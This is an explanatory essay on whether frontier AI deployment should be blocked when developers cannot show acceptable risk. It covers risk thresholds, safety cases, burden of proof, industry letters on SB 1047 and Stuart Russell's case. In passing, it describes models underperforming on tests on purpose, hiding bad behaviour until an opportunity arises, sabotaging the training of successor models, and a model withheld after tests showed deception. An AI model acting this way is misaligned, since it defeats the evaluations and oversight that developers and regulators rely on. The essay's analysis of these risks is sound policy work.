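# When AI Developers Cannot Show an Acceptable Level of Risk: Should Deployment Be Blocked?

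## What it would mean to show that an AI system is safe enough

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable at a given time. The abilities that make such models useful could also contribute to disasters. A model might help a terrorist make a biological weapon, or AI systems might act against human intentions in ways that people cannot correct or stop, which researchers call loss of control. AI companies have argued that governments should not require advanced AI systems to meet a given level of risk, because nobody can yet show that a system does. Critics, most prominently the computer scientist Stuart Russell, conclude from this admission that a developer who cannot show that a system is safe should not deploy it.

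How much the two sides disagree depends on what "safe enough" means and who has to produce the evidence for it. Older industries have terms for discussing both questions, and AI researchers have borrowed most of them.

### Risk and its limits

Safety engineers treat risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. In the simplest version, they multiply the two. A one in ten million annual chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people comes to 0.0001 expected deaths a year, as does a one in ten thousand annual chance of a single death. Most people would not regard these as the same danger, which is a reason to state a limit as both a probability and a size of harm rather than only their product.

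A limit in that form is a risk threshold. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives an example for AI, in which the risk is unacceptable if the yearly probability of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is one in ten million or higher.

A capability threshold is a limit on what a model can do, used in place of a limit on risk because capability is easier to test. One example in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, is the ability to give significant help with chemical or biological weapons to people with only a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. Testers can set a model tasks and see how it does, without having to estimate how many people would attempt such a weapon or how often the police would catch them first.

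Capability thresholds are convenient, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) objects that they mostly capture whether a harm is possible and neglect the outside circumstances that make it more or less likely. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds. A company or regulator first sets the risk threshold by deciding how much risk is too much. Analysts then trace the paths from a model to the harm and work back to the capability at which the risk would exceed that limit. That capability becomes the threshold for everyday decisions. Koessler and colleagues preferred this indirect method because they found direct estimates of AI risk too unreliable to decide anything alone, though they considered risk thresholds the better guide in principle.

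Crossing a capability threshold does not necessarily rule out deploying a model. The *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, separates the question of whether a model has abilities that could enable extreme harm without further safeguards from the question of whether its developer can acceptably deploy it or train it further once those safeguards are in place. A company can answer the first question fairly well and still be unable to say much about the second.

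Absolute risk is the risk a system poses regardless of what other developers do, while marginal risk is the difference from a baseline. In arguments about deployment, the baseline is often the other AI systems already available, so marginal risk means the risk a new system adds to theirs. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, list several other baselines in use, including human performance, the world as it was in 2023 and a company's own previous model.

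The choice of baseline can change the answer. Suppose the yearly chance of a given kind of attack is 1% without AI, and five companies in turn release models that each raise it by 0.2 percentage points. Each company can truthfully report that its model adds little risk compared with the models already on the market, even though the chance of an attack has doubled to 2% by the last release. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic.

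Marginal risk is still useful because it measures what a decision would change. Withholding a model that only repeats what people can easily get elsewhere prevents little harm. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes this point about models whose parameters anyone can download. Marginal risk is also easier to measure than absolute risk, because catastrophes are rare and there is little data for estimating their probability. But Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) also notes that for loss of control, there is no baseline without AI to subtract.

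### Safety cases

The usual proposal is for a developer to show that a model stays below a limit by making a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and other hazardous industries adopted it later.

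Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for an imaginary frontier model. The claim is that the model's risk stays below the threshold of one in ten million per year. The argument is that the model lacks the capabilities to cause such an event, even if it tried. The evidence includes test results, a report from outside testers who attacked the model and a forecast of how much later improvements might add to its abilities. The scope of the case is this model, offered to the public in this way, with an allowance for a year's progress in prompting and in the software around the model. Once progress uses up the allowance, the developer must write a new case. A list of tests would not be enough, because a safety case has to explain why the results imply that the risk is acceptable.

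The format does not specify what level of risk is acceptable. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives 0.1% as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe during a period of deployment, and thousands of deaths as an example of a catastrophe. If the period is a year, that probability is 10,000 times the figure in Buhl and colleagues' sketch, for harm of a similar size. Both numbers are illustrations, but the gap suggests how little agreement there is about what a developer would have to show.

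Clymer and colleagues also sorted the arguments a developer could make into four kinds, which they illustrate with four reasons to believe that a robber will not steal a diamond. The robber may be an infant, may be in jail, or may be someone who does not steal. The fourth reason is that the head of the security service may give an assurance that the diamond is secure.

The infant corresponds to an inability argument, which is that the model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. A red team (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) lists ways a model or its users might cause a disaster. The team then designs harmless proxy tasks that any model capable of the real thing could also do, such as answering questions about the development of biological weapons. Developers train the model on demonstrations of these tasks to bring out any hidden ability. If it still fails,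 they conclude that it lacks the dangerous capability. This conclusion holds only if the red team is about as inventive as real attackers, and only if the training would have exposed a model that was underperforming on purpose. Developers also need a safety margin, since users may later find better ways to draw out what a model can do.

In a control argument, the developer accepts that the model might be able to cause a catastrophe and relies on safeguards, such as monitoring and isolation, to prevent one.

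A trustworthiness argument is more ambitious. The developer argues that the model could cause a catastrophe but would not, because it reliably behaves as intended. The evidence comes from the model's behaviour in tests, which is hard to extend to real use, where the model will meet situations the testers did not think of, including rare inputs that trigger bad behaviour. A model might also behave well while it waits for an opportunity to misbehave. Clymer and colleagues expected that ruling this out would take fundamental research advances.

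The last kind of argument, deference, applies when AI systems have become too complex for people to judge. Developers would then rely on credible AI advisers to judge that a system is safe. Somebody would still have to show first that the advisers are trustworthy, and in 2024 Clymer and colleagues thought that existing systems fell far short of this. They expected developers to move through the four arguments roughly in order as models improved. A model that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities, so its developer could no longer use the inability argument.

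Specialists in safety engineering have doubts about how AI researchers use safety cases. Feakins and colleagues complain that most safety cases for AI rest on the developer's failure to find problems at the time of deployment. They point out that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout the design, and that passing the final tests is only one step in the argument. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) raise a newer worry in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, which is that people may rely on safety cases they don't understand, because companies are in a hurry and AI can draft the documents.

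Clymer and colleagues suggest, as one remedy, that independent experts write an opposing "risk case", so that the system goes "on trial". Feakins and colleagues reply that Britain's Ministry of Defence, among others, has already reviewed and rejected the idea, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. Whatever the remedy's merits, a trial needs rules about who must prove what, and to what standard.

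### Who must prove what

The burden of proof determines whether the developer must show that a system is safe or the regulator must show that it is dangerous. A safety case puts this burden on the developer. Buhl and colleagues write that reviewers should assume a system is unsafe until they have convincing arguments to the contrary. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes this as a shift from identifying failures after they happen to proving safety. The US congressman Ro Khanna (2026) has called for a law requiring certification before release, with criminal penalties for releasing models without it.

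The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be before a safety claim counts as shown. If the risk threshold is a one in a million chance of disaster per year, the standard of proof is how confident a reviewer must be that the true risk is below that. Even a strict threshold can demand little if the standard of proof is lax, because a developer then needs only a plausible argument that the risk is tiny. In established industries, a technical standard can specify how much assurance is enough. None exists for frontier AI, as *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) observes, so developers have had to decide for themselves. Anthropic's policy recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety at each of its capability thresholds, and the company concedes that one actor's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's.

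The burden and standard of proof matter most when the evidence is inconclusive. A wide range of evidence would fail to show that a model is safe without showing that it is unsafe. Suppose a model's test results would leave a fair-minded reviewer 60% confident that it meets the risk threshold and 40% confident that it does not. (The 40% is the chance that the risk is above the threshold, not the chance of disaster.) Suppose also that the party with the burden needs 20% confidence to succeed under a low standard and 95% under a high one.

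| | Low standard (20%) | High standard (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer must show that the model is safe** | Deployment goes ahead: 60% confidence in safety is more than enough. | Deployment is blocked until the developer has better evidence, however long that takes. |
| **Regulator must show that the model is dangerous** | Deployment is blocked: 40% confidence in danger is more than enough. | Deployment goes ahead until the regulator has better evidence, which may come only from an accident. |

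The same model with the same test results is blocked in two cells and released in the other two. Putting the burden on developers therefore guarantees little if the standard is low, and a regulator who can act on reasonable suspicion may be stricter than one who requires only a plausible argument from developers. At a standard of 95%, who bears the burden determines whether a model is released whenever confidence in its safety lies between 5% and 95%. At a standard of 50%, the burden matters only when confidence is exactly 50%. When companies claim that nobody can yet show the required safety, they imply that frontier models would land in the upper right-hand cell. Critics agree, and think frontier models belong there.

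Inconclusive results are already a practical problem. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross one of its capability thresholds for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out confidently was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It also published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model. In 2025, as Williams and colleagues recount, it had released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards before it had determined whether the model needed them. Developers can therefore respond to inconclusive results without blocking deployment, but in both cases Anthropic set the standard and judged whether it had met it.

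### What a block could apply to

Deployment can be public or internal. Public deployment means releasing a model to customers, whether through a website or as a download. Internal deployment means using it inside the company that built it, for instance to write the company's software or do AI research. Training comes before both. Clymer and colleagues include internal use in the deployment decisions that need a safety case, and say that developers could adapt the method to decide whether to continue training.

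Blocking only the public release would keep a dangerous model away from ordinary users. It would do less to prevent theft of the model from the company's servers, and nothing to reduce the risks of the developer's own use of it. According to Anthropic's policy, the near-term danger of sabotage is mainly inside AI companies, where a heavily used model could interfere with the training of its successors and with the evidence about their safety. Blocking internal deployment would address that danger, but it would also prevent some of the research that might strengthen the next safety case.

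A block on training would be the most far-reaching kind, and developers would have to make their case for safety before the model existed to be tested. They would have to rely on tests of earlier models and on forecasts of what the new model could do, given the computing power used to train it.

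## The industry argument that no required risk level can be met yet

Stuart Russell, a critic of the industry, gave the bluntest statement of its position in a January 2026 webinar. He said that when somebody proposes a legal limit on risk, technology companies reply, "We don't know how to comply with any requirement on risk," and conclude that governments may not impose one. The quotation comes from *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), Stellar Moments' written summary of the session. Russell was paraphrasing the companies as a group, so the quotation is weak evidence of what any one of them believes, and their own documents are more varied.

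### What companies and investors have written

Most of those documents concern SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed. It would have made developers of the most expensive models adopt safety plans, which the state could have enforced before any harm occurred. Early drafts included a "positive safety determination", in which a developer concluded before training that a model would have no hazardous capability. The standard in a later draft was "reasonable assurance" that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. No draft specified a probability, so the industry was objecting to a looser requirement than a risk threshold.

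Chamber of Progress (2024), a technology trade association, wrote in March that a positive safety determination "appears effectively impossible". It argued that a developer would have to make the determination before anyone knew what the model could do, and account for abilities that outside experts might later add by modifying it. In May, the California Chamber of Commerce and nine other business associations (2024) objected that company officers would have to certify the determination under penalty of perjury, even though the certainty it required was "impracticable if not impossible to obtain". They wanted California to wait until the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had finished its work on AI safety.

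Meta made a similar objection. Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes a letter in which a Meta vice president accused Wiener, the bill's author, of "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist". The Software & Information Industry Association, which had also signed the May letter, and the Consumer Technology Association gave the fullest version of the argument in August. SIIA and CTA (2024) wrote that the bill assumed developers could assure the safety of their models, which in turn assumed that standards existed for measuring the risk. Because there were none, they argued, developers would have to "attempt the impossible" and anticipate every way somebody might misuse a model.

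That last complaint overstated what the bill required. So did *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024), whose signatories feared that developers would have to guarantee that nobody could misuse their models. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which also opposed the bill, quoted its statement that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". The firm complained that the bill didn't explain what the phrase did mean. This is a better objection, because a developer who doesn't know the standard of proof can't tell how much evidence to collect.

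Two of the leading developers made different arguments. OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill because it thought the federal government, not a state, should regulate frontier models. It did not argue in its letter that developers were unable to show their models to be safe. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised any of the bill's provisions, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024).

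Anthropic (2024) took a position closer to that of the trade groups but conceded more than they did, writing in July that private companies lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks and that regulation should supply some. It also said that AI safety was a young field in which finding best practices still took original research. Anthropic's leaders had spent months drafting its own safety policy, and they found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. The company therefore opposed letting the state sue developers for large penalties before any harm had occurred. Amendments later removed most of this power, but Anthropic (2024) still worried in August that the attorney general could seek court orders before harm occurred.

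Russell's paraphrase fits Meta and the trade associations fairly well, except that it omits "yet". They mostly asked legislators to wait for standards, and SIIA and CTA described the science of measurement as in its infancy. But nobody said how long the wait might be. In February 2026, nearly two years after the California Chamber of Commerce asked legislators to let NIST finish its work, Anthropic was still reporting that it could not determine, with the existing science of evaluation, whether its models had crossed its own thresholds.

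Companies do set thresholds for themselves. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes this as difficult because the technology moves fast, many factors contribute to the risk, and researchers are only beginning to understand it. The Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) reports an emerging industry consensus on one core threshold for biology. In its June 2025 technical report, the Forum left open which baseline companies should measure risk against, and said that deciding on an acceptable balance of risk and benefit would require public discussion.

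The Forum's members thus accept limits, including some at which a company may pause deployment or further development until it has sufficient safeguards. The companies chose these limits themselves, and the limits mostly concern capabilities. Even these limits can be poorly justified. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), an advocacy group's review of company policies, noted that Anthropic had not explained how it defined its capability thresholds for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and that the company had called itself "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold".

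### From test results to a legal limit

The strongest version of the industry argument combines points from several of these documents. It starts with the gap between what developers can test and what a risk threshold covers.

Suppose a law caps the yearly chance of a successful biological attack aided by a model at one in 1,000. To check a model against this limit, an analyst must estimate at least how many groups will attempt an attack in a year and how much the model adds to each group's chance of success. Suppose experts put the first number between one and ten, and the second between one in 10,000 and one in 100. The yearly risk is then somewhere between one in 10,000 and about one in ten, so the model could be well within the limit or exceed it a hundredfold. Tests of the model can narrow only the second estimate. Even if they made it exact, the number of groups would still be uncertain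 by a factor of ten.

Real estimates would involve more unknowns than this. Koessler and colleagues point out that there are few past incidents from which to estimate frequencies, and that researchers have a poor understanding of how AI systems work and why they fail. An analyst may also overlook how a disaster would actually happen. Existing information is divided between companies, which know what their models can do and how customers use them, and governments, which have the intelligence about who might want to carry out an attack.

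The effect of a legal limit in these conditions depends on the standard of proof. If the regulator requires strong evidence, no developer can supply it, and the limit works as a ban. SIIA and CTA thought SB 1047 would effectively ban any model adaptable enough to be useful, and Chamber of Progress suspected that the bill's real aim was to stop development.

If the regulator accepts weak evidence, developers will supply numbers that don't mean much. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies could exploit the uncertainty to get whatever result they wanted, "with an added veneer of plausibility". Similarly, Andreessen Horowitz predicted that lawyers would advise companies to list every risk they could think of in written certifications, to avoid prosecution for leaving one out, and that regulators would learn little from the list. The firm cited research on financial reporting in which analysts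 made worse decisions once companies disclosed more than a certain amount.

On this view, the law should require only what developers can provide. Anthropic's July 2024 letter contains the most developed proposal of this kind. Any company that spent more than $100 million training a model would have to publish a safety plan, but the state would not prescribe or enforce the plan's contents. The state could punish a company for failing to publish a plan or for misrepresenting whether it followed one. If a plan fell short of best practice in a way that contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share liability. Anthropic expected good practices to emerge as companies experimented. It added that people who doubted catastrophic risks should like the scheme too, because they could decline to guard against those risks "at their own peril".

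The danger would extend to other people as well as the developers. Liability deters a company from causing damage it could pay for, but a large enough catastrophe would cost far more than everything the company owns. A developer who wrongly dismissed the risk would also see no reason to take precautions until it was too late. Publishing a plan would let outsiders object beforehand, but under Anthropic's scheme nobody would have had to listen to them unless the danger was imminent.

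The same starting point can lead to heavier regulation. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) agree that many safety practices are immature and that developers are best placed to improve them, but they assume that developers' incentives don't match the public interest. For both reasons, they recommend that governments start with broad principles, such as a duty to make systems safe and secure, and have regulators and third parties closely monitor compliance. More specific rules could follow as regulators gain expertise.

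### Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity"

In 2024, the companies mostly predicted that they would be unable to show how risky their models were. In February 2026, Anthropic published the third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* and explained from experience, in an accompanying post, why parts of the earlier versions had not worked.

Anthropic's original policy of September 2023 consisted of conditional commitments to introduce stricter safeguards if a model exceeded a certain capability level. Once the company could show that a model could help produce biological weapons, it would present the evidence to governments and competitors, hoping to persuade them to act as well.

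This required being able to tell when a model had crossed a threshold, but Anthropic found its thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Some models clearly came close to a threshold, but the company could not determine whether they had passed it. It calls this the "zone of ambiguity" and gives biology as its example.

A model that fails a quick test of basic knowledge about a dangerous biological procedure is unlikely to be much help to somebody attempting it. Anthropic's models now pass most of the tests that the company can run quickly and easily, so it can no longer make a strong argument that the risk is low. But passing these tests doesn't establish that the risk is high, because making a weapon also takes practical skill. A model may do well on written questions and still be of little use to a novice in a laboratory.

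The natural next step is to test whether models help with physical laboratory work. Anthropic supported an extensive study of this kind, known as a wet-lab trial, but reports that the results are still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. This delay weakens arguments for safety more than arguments for danger. A reassuring result would not carry over to the newer models, but an alarming one probably would, because a stronger model is unlikely to be less helpful.

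Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards despite the ambiguity, as it had with Claude Opus 4. But the ambiguity weakened its case outside the company, because a developer that is unsure whether its model is dangerous has little to persuade a reluctant government with.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and replaces some hard commitments with public goals on which the company will grade itself. Anthropic gives three reasons for these changes: risk is difficult to measure, the political climate is hostile to regulation, and one company could hardly meet the strictest requirements alone. The third reason concerns the cost and feasibility of safeguards, and would remain a problem even if the tests were perfect.

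Anthropic's experience is also a problem for the industry argument as a whole. Companies prefer capability thresholds because capabilities are supposed to be easier to test than risks, but the zone of ambiguity is uncertainty about whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. If a legal limit is unreasonable whenever developers cannot show that their models are below it, then capability limits are becoming unreasonable too, at least for biology, and the law could require only plans and disclosure. But if Anthropic was right to treat an ambiguous result as though the model had crossed the threshold, a law could require every company to do the same.

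### Scholars who distrust the estimates

Trade associations have an interest in avoiding regulation, but some researchers without that interest have also concluded that estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to deserve much weight. These researchers disagree about what governments should do in response.

Koessler and colleagues are more favourable to limits, and see several advantages in stating how much risk is too much. A company that sets the figure in advance can't wait to see its risk estimate before deciding what is acceptable. Measuring dangers in a common unit, such as expected deaths, would show whether the company was putting too much effort into one and too little into another. Regulators could also let companies find the cheapest way to stay below the limit, instead of prescribing safeguards that may soon be out of date.

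Koessler and colleagues weigh this against the unreliability of the estimates, the temptation to produce artificially low ones, and the difficulty of agreeing on a figure. Other industries have not agreed on one either. In a survey they cite, the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. They do not think the difficulty is a reason for postponing the question, since companies already accept some level of risk whenever they release a model, without saying what it is.

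They recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them. If an estimate exceeded the threshold, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, who could have the power to veto the release. Or it might have to run further tests with outside evaluators. To make it harder to arrive at a convenient total, different assessors could each estimate one stage of a biological attack, such as acquiring or releasing the agent, without being asked about the whole.

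This answers part of the industry argument. A limit need not ban deployment or encourage companies to invent numbers, because crossing it can trigger scrutiny instead of an automatic refusal. But a company could then exceed the limit and carry on. Koessler and colleagues accept that a company might leave a capability threshold unchanged, despite an estimate that the risk is too high, if it has good reasons to distrust the estimate. Given how unreliable they consider these estimates, a company could easily find such reasons.

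The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more sceptical. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they consider how a forecaster might justify a probability of human extinction from AI to somebody who doubts it.

One way to estimate a risk is to count similar events, as insurers do with car accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no events are similar enough for AI. Forecasters have used the extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution as comparisons, but neither helps much in judging whether people could lose control of a superintelligent machine. Another way is to calculate the risk from a reliable theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, but there is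 no comparable theory of technological progress and politics.

That leaves the forecaster's judgement, which varies widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median among forecasters with strong track records was 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and another quarter said 0.25% or less. Few participants changed their minds, even after months of trying to persuade one another.

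Track records don't help to decide whom to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they are asked about, with the probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always reports the true probability. The other never reports less than 1%, and so overstates a one in a million risk by a factor of 10,000. Their forecasts differ only on the 1% of events with probabilities below 1%, and their scores on those events differ very little. It would take about 100 million forecasts under one standard scoring rule, and about a trillion under another, to be 95% confident that the honest forecaster would score better, so nobody could detect the exaggeration in practice.

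Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict AI development based on such numbers. They prefer policies that would do some good whatever the true risk is, even if it is negligible. They argue that those who want restrictions should have to provide the evidence, because a government that respects liberty needs better grounds for a restriction than a disputed belief that many sensible citizens don't share.

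Their evidence concerns human extinction over many decades. It is most relevant to loss of control, which has no precedent. It is less relevant to the chance that a particular model will help somebody carry out an attack within a year, because analysts can study past attacks and run experiments on parts of that problem. Their argument also undermines reassuring numbers. If nobody can justify an estimate of 10%, a developer who put one in ten million in a safety case would be relying on the same kind of guesswork.

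Aryeh Englander, a reader, asked in a comment on the essay how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, or would probably increase the risk, if forecasts are as unreliable as they think. He favoured policies that would help even if the danger were negligible, but thought that they should also help if it were high. The unreliability of the estimates doesn't settle who should bear the burden. Narayanan and Kapoor assign it as they do because of a political principle about freedom. Somebody who thinks that people also have a right not to be exposed to other people's risks could accept the same evidence and assign the burden to developers.

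### Whether a limit requires a measurement

Even if the companies are right that nobody can measure the risk, it doesn't follow that the risk is small. A regulator who thinks a model's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe is equally likely to be one in a million or one in 100 should put the overall chance at about one in 200, almost all of it from the higher figure. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that the equal weights are as made up as any other forecast, and that one can justify almost any restriction by giving some weight to a frightening possibility. The calculation is therefore a poor basis for a precise rule. But a regulator who ignored the higher figure would also be giving it a made-up weight, zero, with no better evidence.

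Some opponents of SB 1047 did slip from one claim to the other. Chamber of Progress argued that a model's capabilities are not truly knowable before training, and in the same letter dismissed the bill's "nightmare scenarios" as having no basis in reality. If a model's capabilities can't be known before training, it is hard to see how anyone could be so sure that those scenarios are baseless.

A developer can comply with any limit on the risk from its models by not releasing them, so compliance is "impossible" only in the sense that the companies cannot also release the models they want to release. The difficulty also varies between models. Anthropic writes that it can *no longer* make a strong argument that biological risks are low, which implies that it once could, for models that failed the quick tests. A law that required such an argument would have allowed those models to be released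 and blocked their successors. This standard would have been looser than a stated probability and would have covered only one danger, but a developer could have met it.

A strict requirement would therefore act more like a limit on capability than a ban on AI. The limit would rise as measurement methods improved, and companies would have a commercial reason to improve them. In the meantime, society would lose whatever good the withheld models might have done, and that loss could be large if the methods took decades to arrive. The companies' evidence about measurement supports the claim that this loss would occur, but it doesn't show that the loss would be too great. That depends on how valuable the models are and how dangerous they might be.

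## The objection that systems not shown to be safe should not be deployed

Stuart Russell largely accepts what the companies say about measurement but draws the opposite conclusion. He is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. According to Stellar Moments, he said in the January 2026 webinar that the companies' argument "wouldn't go down too well for nuclear power stations", or for medicines, buildings or aeroplanes. A company that couldn't say how likely its reactor was to melt down would not expect permission to switch it on.

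Russell told the audience that "the situation that we're in" with AI is like that of an imaginary aviation industry that never built mechanical aircraft and instead bred very large birds to carry passengers. When the regulator asks for evidence of safety, the companies reply that they can't guarantee anything because they don't know how the birds work. The birds keep eating the passengers or dropping them in the ocean, and the companies disclaim liability.

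The comparison shows why developers' ignorance of their own product is a poor excuse. It is less helpful on the question of evidence, because a regulator could ground these birds on their record alone, whoever had the burden of proof. A harder case would be a bird that had carried passengers safely for years, though its breeders couldn't explain why. People rode horses for thousands of years on roughly that basis, and doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing how they work, because trials have shown their effects. A good record can make up for poor understanding when accidents are common enough to count and leave survivors to record them. Nobody can compile such a record for human extinction, the risk that worries Russell most.

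### A limit of one in 100 million

In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, Russell (2023) told a US Senate forum that developers should have to "demonstrate rigorously to regulators that their systems are safe" before releasing them. He admitted that "safe" was too vague to serve as a requirement, and suggested starting with proof that a system would not do certain plainly unacceptable things, such as copying itself, breaking into other computers, revealing classified information that matters to national security, or defaming real people. A system that did any of these would have to come off the market immediately. Russell called such rules necessary for safety but not sufficient, and hoped they would push developers into research on making AI predictable.

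By the end of 2025 he had settled on a limit for AI of a one in 100 million chance per year of extinction or loss of control. He explained the figure in a podcast interview, The Diary Of CEO's *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025). By his account, society tolerates a one in a million chance per year that a nuclear plant will melt down, and the best plants achieve one in ten million. Extinction would be much worse than a meltdown, so the limit for AI should be lower. He puts the risk of extinction that people already face from giant asteroids at between one in 500 million and one in a billion per year, and his limit falls between that and the meltdown risk at the best nuclear plants.

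Russell's derivation is loose and varies. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, Whitworth quotes him as starting from a meltdown limit of one in ten million and arriving at a range from one in 100 million to one in a billion. In a comment for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), Russell described one in 100 million as "in line with nuclear reactor requirements", although it is 100 times stricter than the requirement he gave on the podcast.

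The limit is less strict than it sounds when measured in expected deaths. With about eight billion people alive, a one in 100 million chance of extinction comes to 80 expected deaths a year, while a one in a million chance of a reactor meltdown that killed 10,000 people comes to 0.01. To match the reactor's figure, the limit for AI would have to be close to one in a trillion, a number Russell also mentioned on the podcast.

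He then compares the limit with risk estimates from the heads of AI companies. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has put the chance of a catastrophe from AI at 25%, and Sundar Pichai of Google has said 10%. Russell concludes that AI systems would have to become millions of times safer. His limit is yearly, while the estimates are guesses about the total risk over an unstated period, but correcting for this makes little difference to his conclusion. A 25% risk spread evenly over 25 years is about 1.1% a year, still about a million times his limit.

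The guesses give the objection weaker support. Russell calls the 25% figure "a seat of the pants guess" and says the companies "actually have no idea", which is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's view that nobody can justify such numbers. But Russell uses the guesses only as a sign that the danger deserves attention. He argues for blocking deployment because nobody has shown that the risk is low, and that argument would still hold if every chief executive's estimate were wrong.

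### The argument in steps

Russell has not set out his reasoning as a formal argument, but it comes to this:

1. A company may expose people to a grave risk without their consent only if it has shown that the risk is below an acceptable limit.
2. Deploying a frontier model exposes people to a grave risk without their consent.
3. Developers cannot show that this risk is below the limit.
4. Developers therefore may not deploy frontier models.

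Russell raises the issue of consent in almost every interview. He says AI companies are playing Russian roulette with every human being "without our permission", and in AFP's *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert* he calls it "a total dereliction of duty" for governments to let them. He told Whitworth that building AI more powerful than humans would be like putting the whole world on a plane that takes off and never lands. Nobody could opt out of that risk the way someone who distrusts an airline can stay at home.

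People routinely impose small risks on one another without consent, as drivers do on pedestrians. A rule that required consent for every risk would forbid driving, so the first step needs a limit. That limit should depend partly on what people get in return. At a conference in Munich in January 2026, Russell himself gave the clear benefits of nuclear power as a reason for accepting its risk, according to The New World's *Germansplaining*. Someone who expects AI to cure major diseases could therefore accept his principle and still argue for a looser limit. A legislature might also consent on its citizens' behalf, but it has no authority to consent for people elsewhere.

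How much the third step demands depends on what "show" means, and Russell's language varies. On the podcast he asks companies to "prove to us" that the risk is below the limit. In *AI: What If We Succeed?*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, he says that people need "formal mathematical guarantees". He told Whitworth that nobody should board the plane without being "absolutely sure" that everyone had done their job.

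Nuclear operators have never met the last of these standards. Russell describes how they analyse a plant's components, backup systems, monitors and operating procedures to calculate how likely the plant is to fail. The result is an estimate that depends on assumptions, and some risk remains. His argument requires no more than this from AI developers. If it required certainty, the limit would have to be zero rather than one in 100 million.

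Russell wants governments to impose the requirement because he thinks companies can't impose it on themselves. Fortune (2026) quotes him saying that each of the main chief executives "wants to disarm" but would lose the job to someone less cautious. He told NDTV that one of them considered a Chernobyl-scale disaster the best case, since it would at least get governments to regulate. He also favours making companies liable for harm, which would lead insurers to demand safety work, at least against disasters small enough to pay for.

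In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), Russell said that companies were now planning to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His claim is stronger than the index's own findings. The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally, in some cases because competitors might not pause. A company that reserves the right to keep up with its rivals has not announced that it will release a system it knows to be unsafe.

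In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed that the model was deceptive. "I think it's about time," Russell said, according to The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. OpenAI acted on evidence of a problem, but Russell's rule would also hold back a model whose tests had found nothing wrong, until its developer could show that the risk was low.

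### Changing how developers build AI

The argument so far would leave developers free to keep their methods and wait until they can measure the risk. Russell doubts that waiting would help, and so he adds a second stage:

5. If developers cannot show that present systems are below the limit, they will not find it easier with more capable systems built in the same way.
6. Developers must therefore change how they build AI before they can deploy more capable systems.

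*AI Safety Index Released* (Hardin, 2024) quotes the clearest version of this objection, from Russell. He says that nothing the companies do provides "any kind of quantitative guarantee of safety", that such guarantees don't seem possible for giant black boxes trained on vast amounts of data, and that "it's only going to get harder" as the systems grow. He adds that it is possible that the current direction can never support the necessary guarantees, "in which case it's really a dead end".

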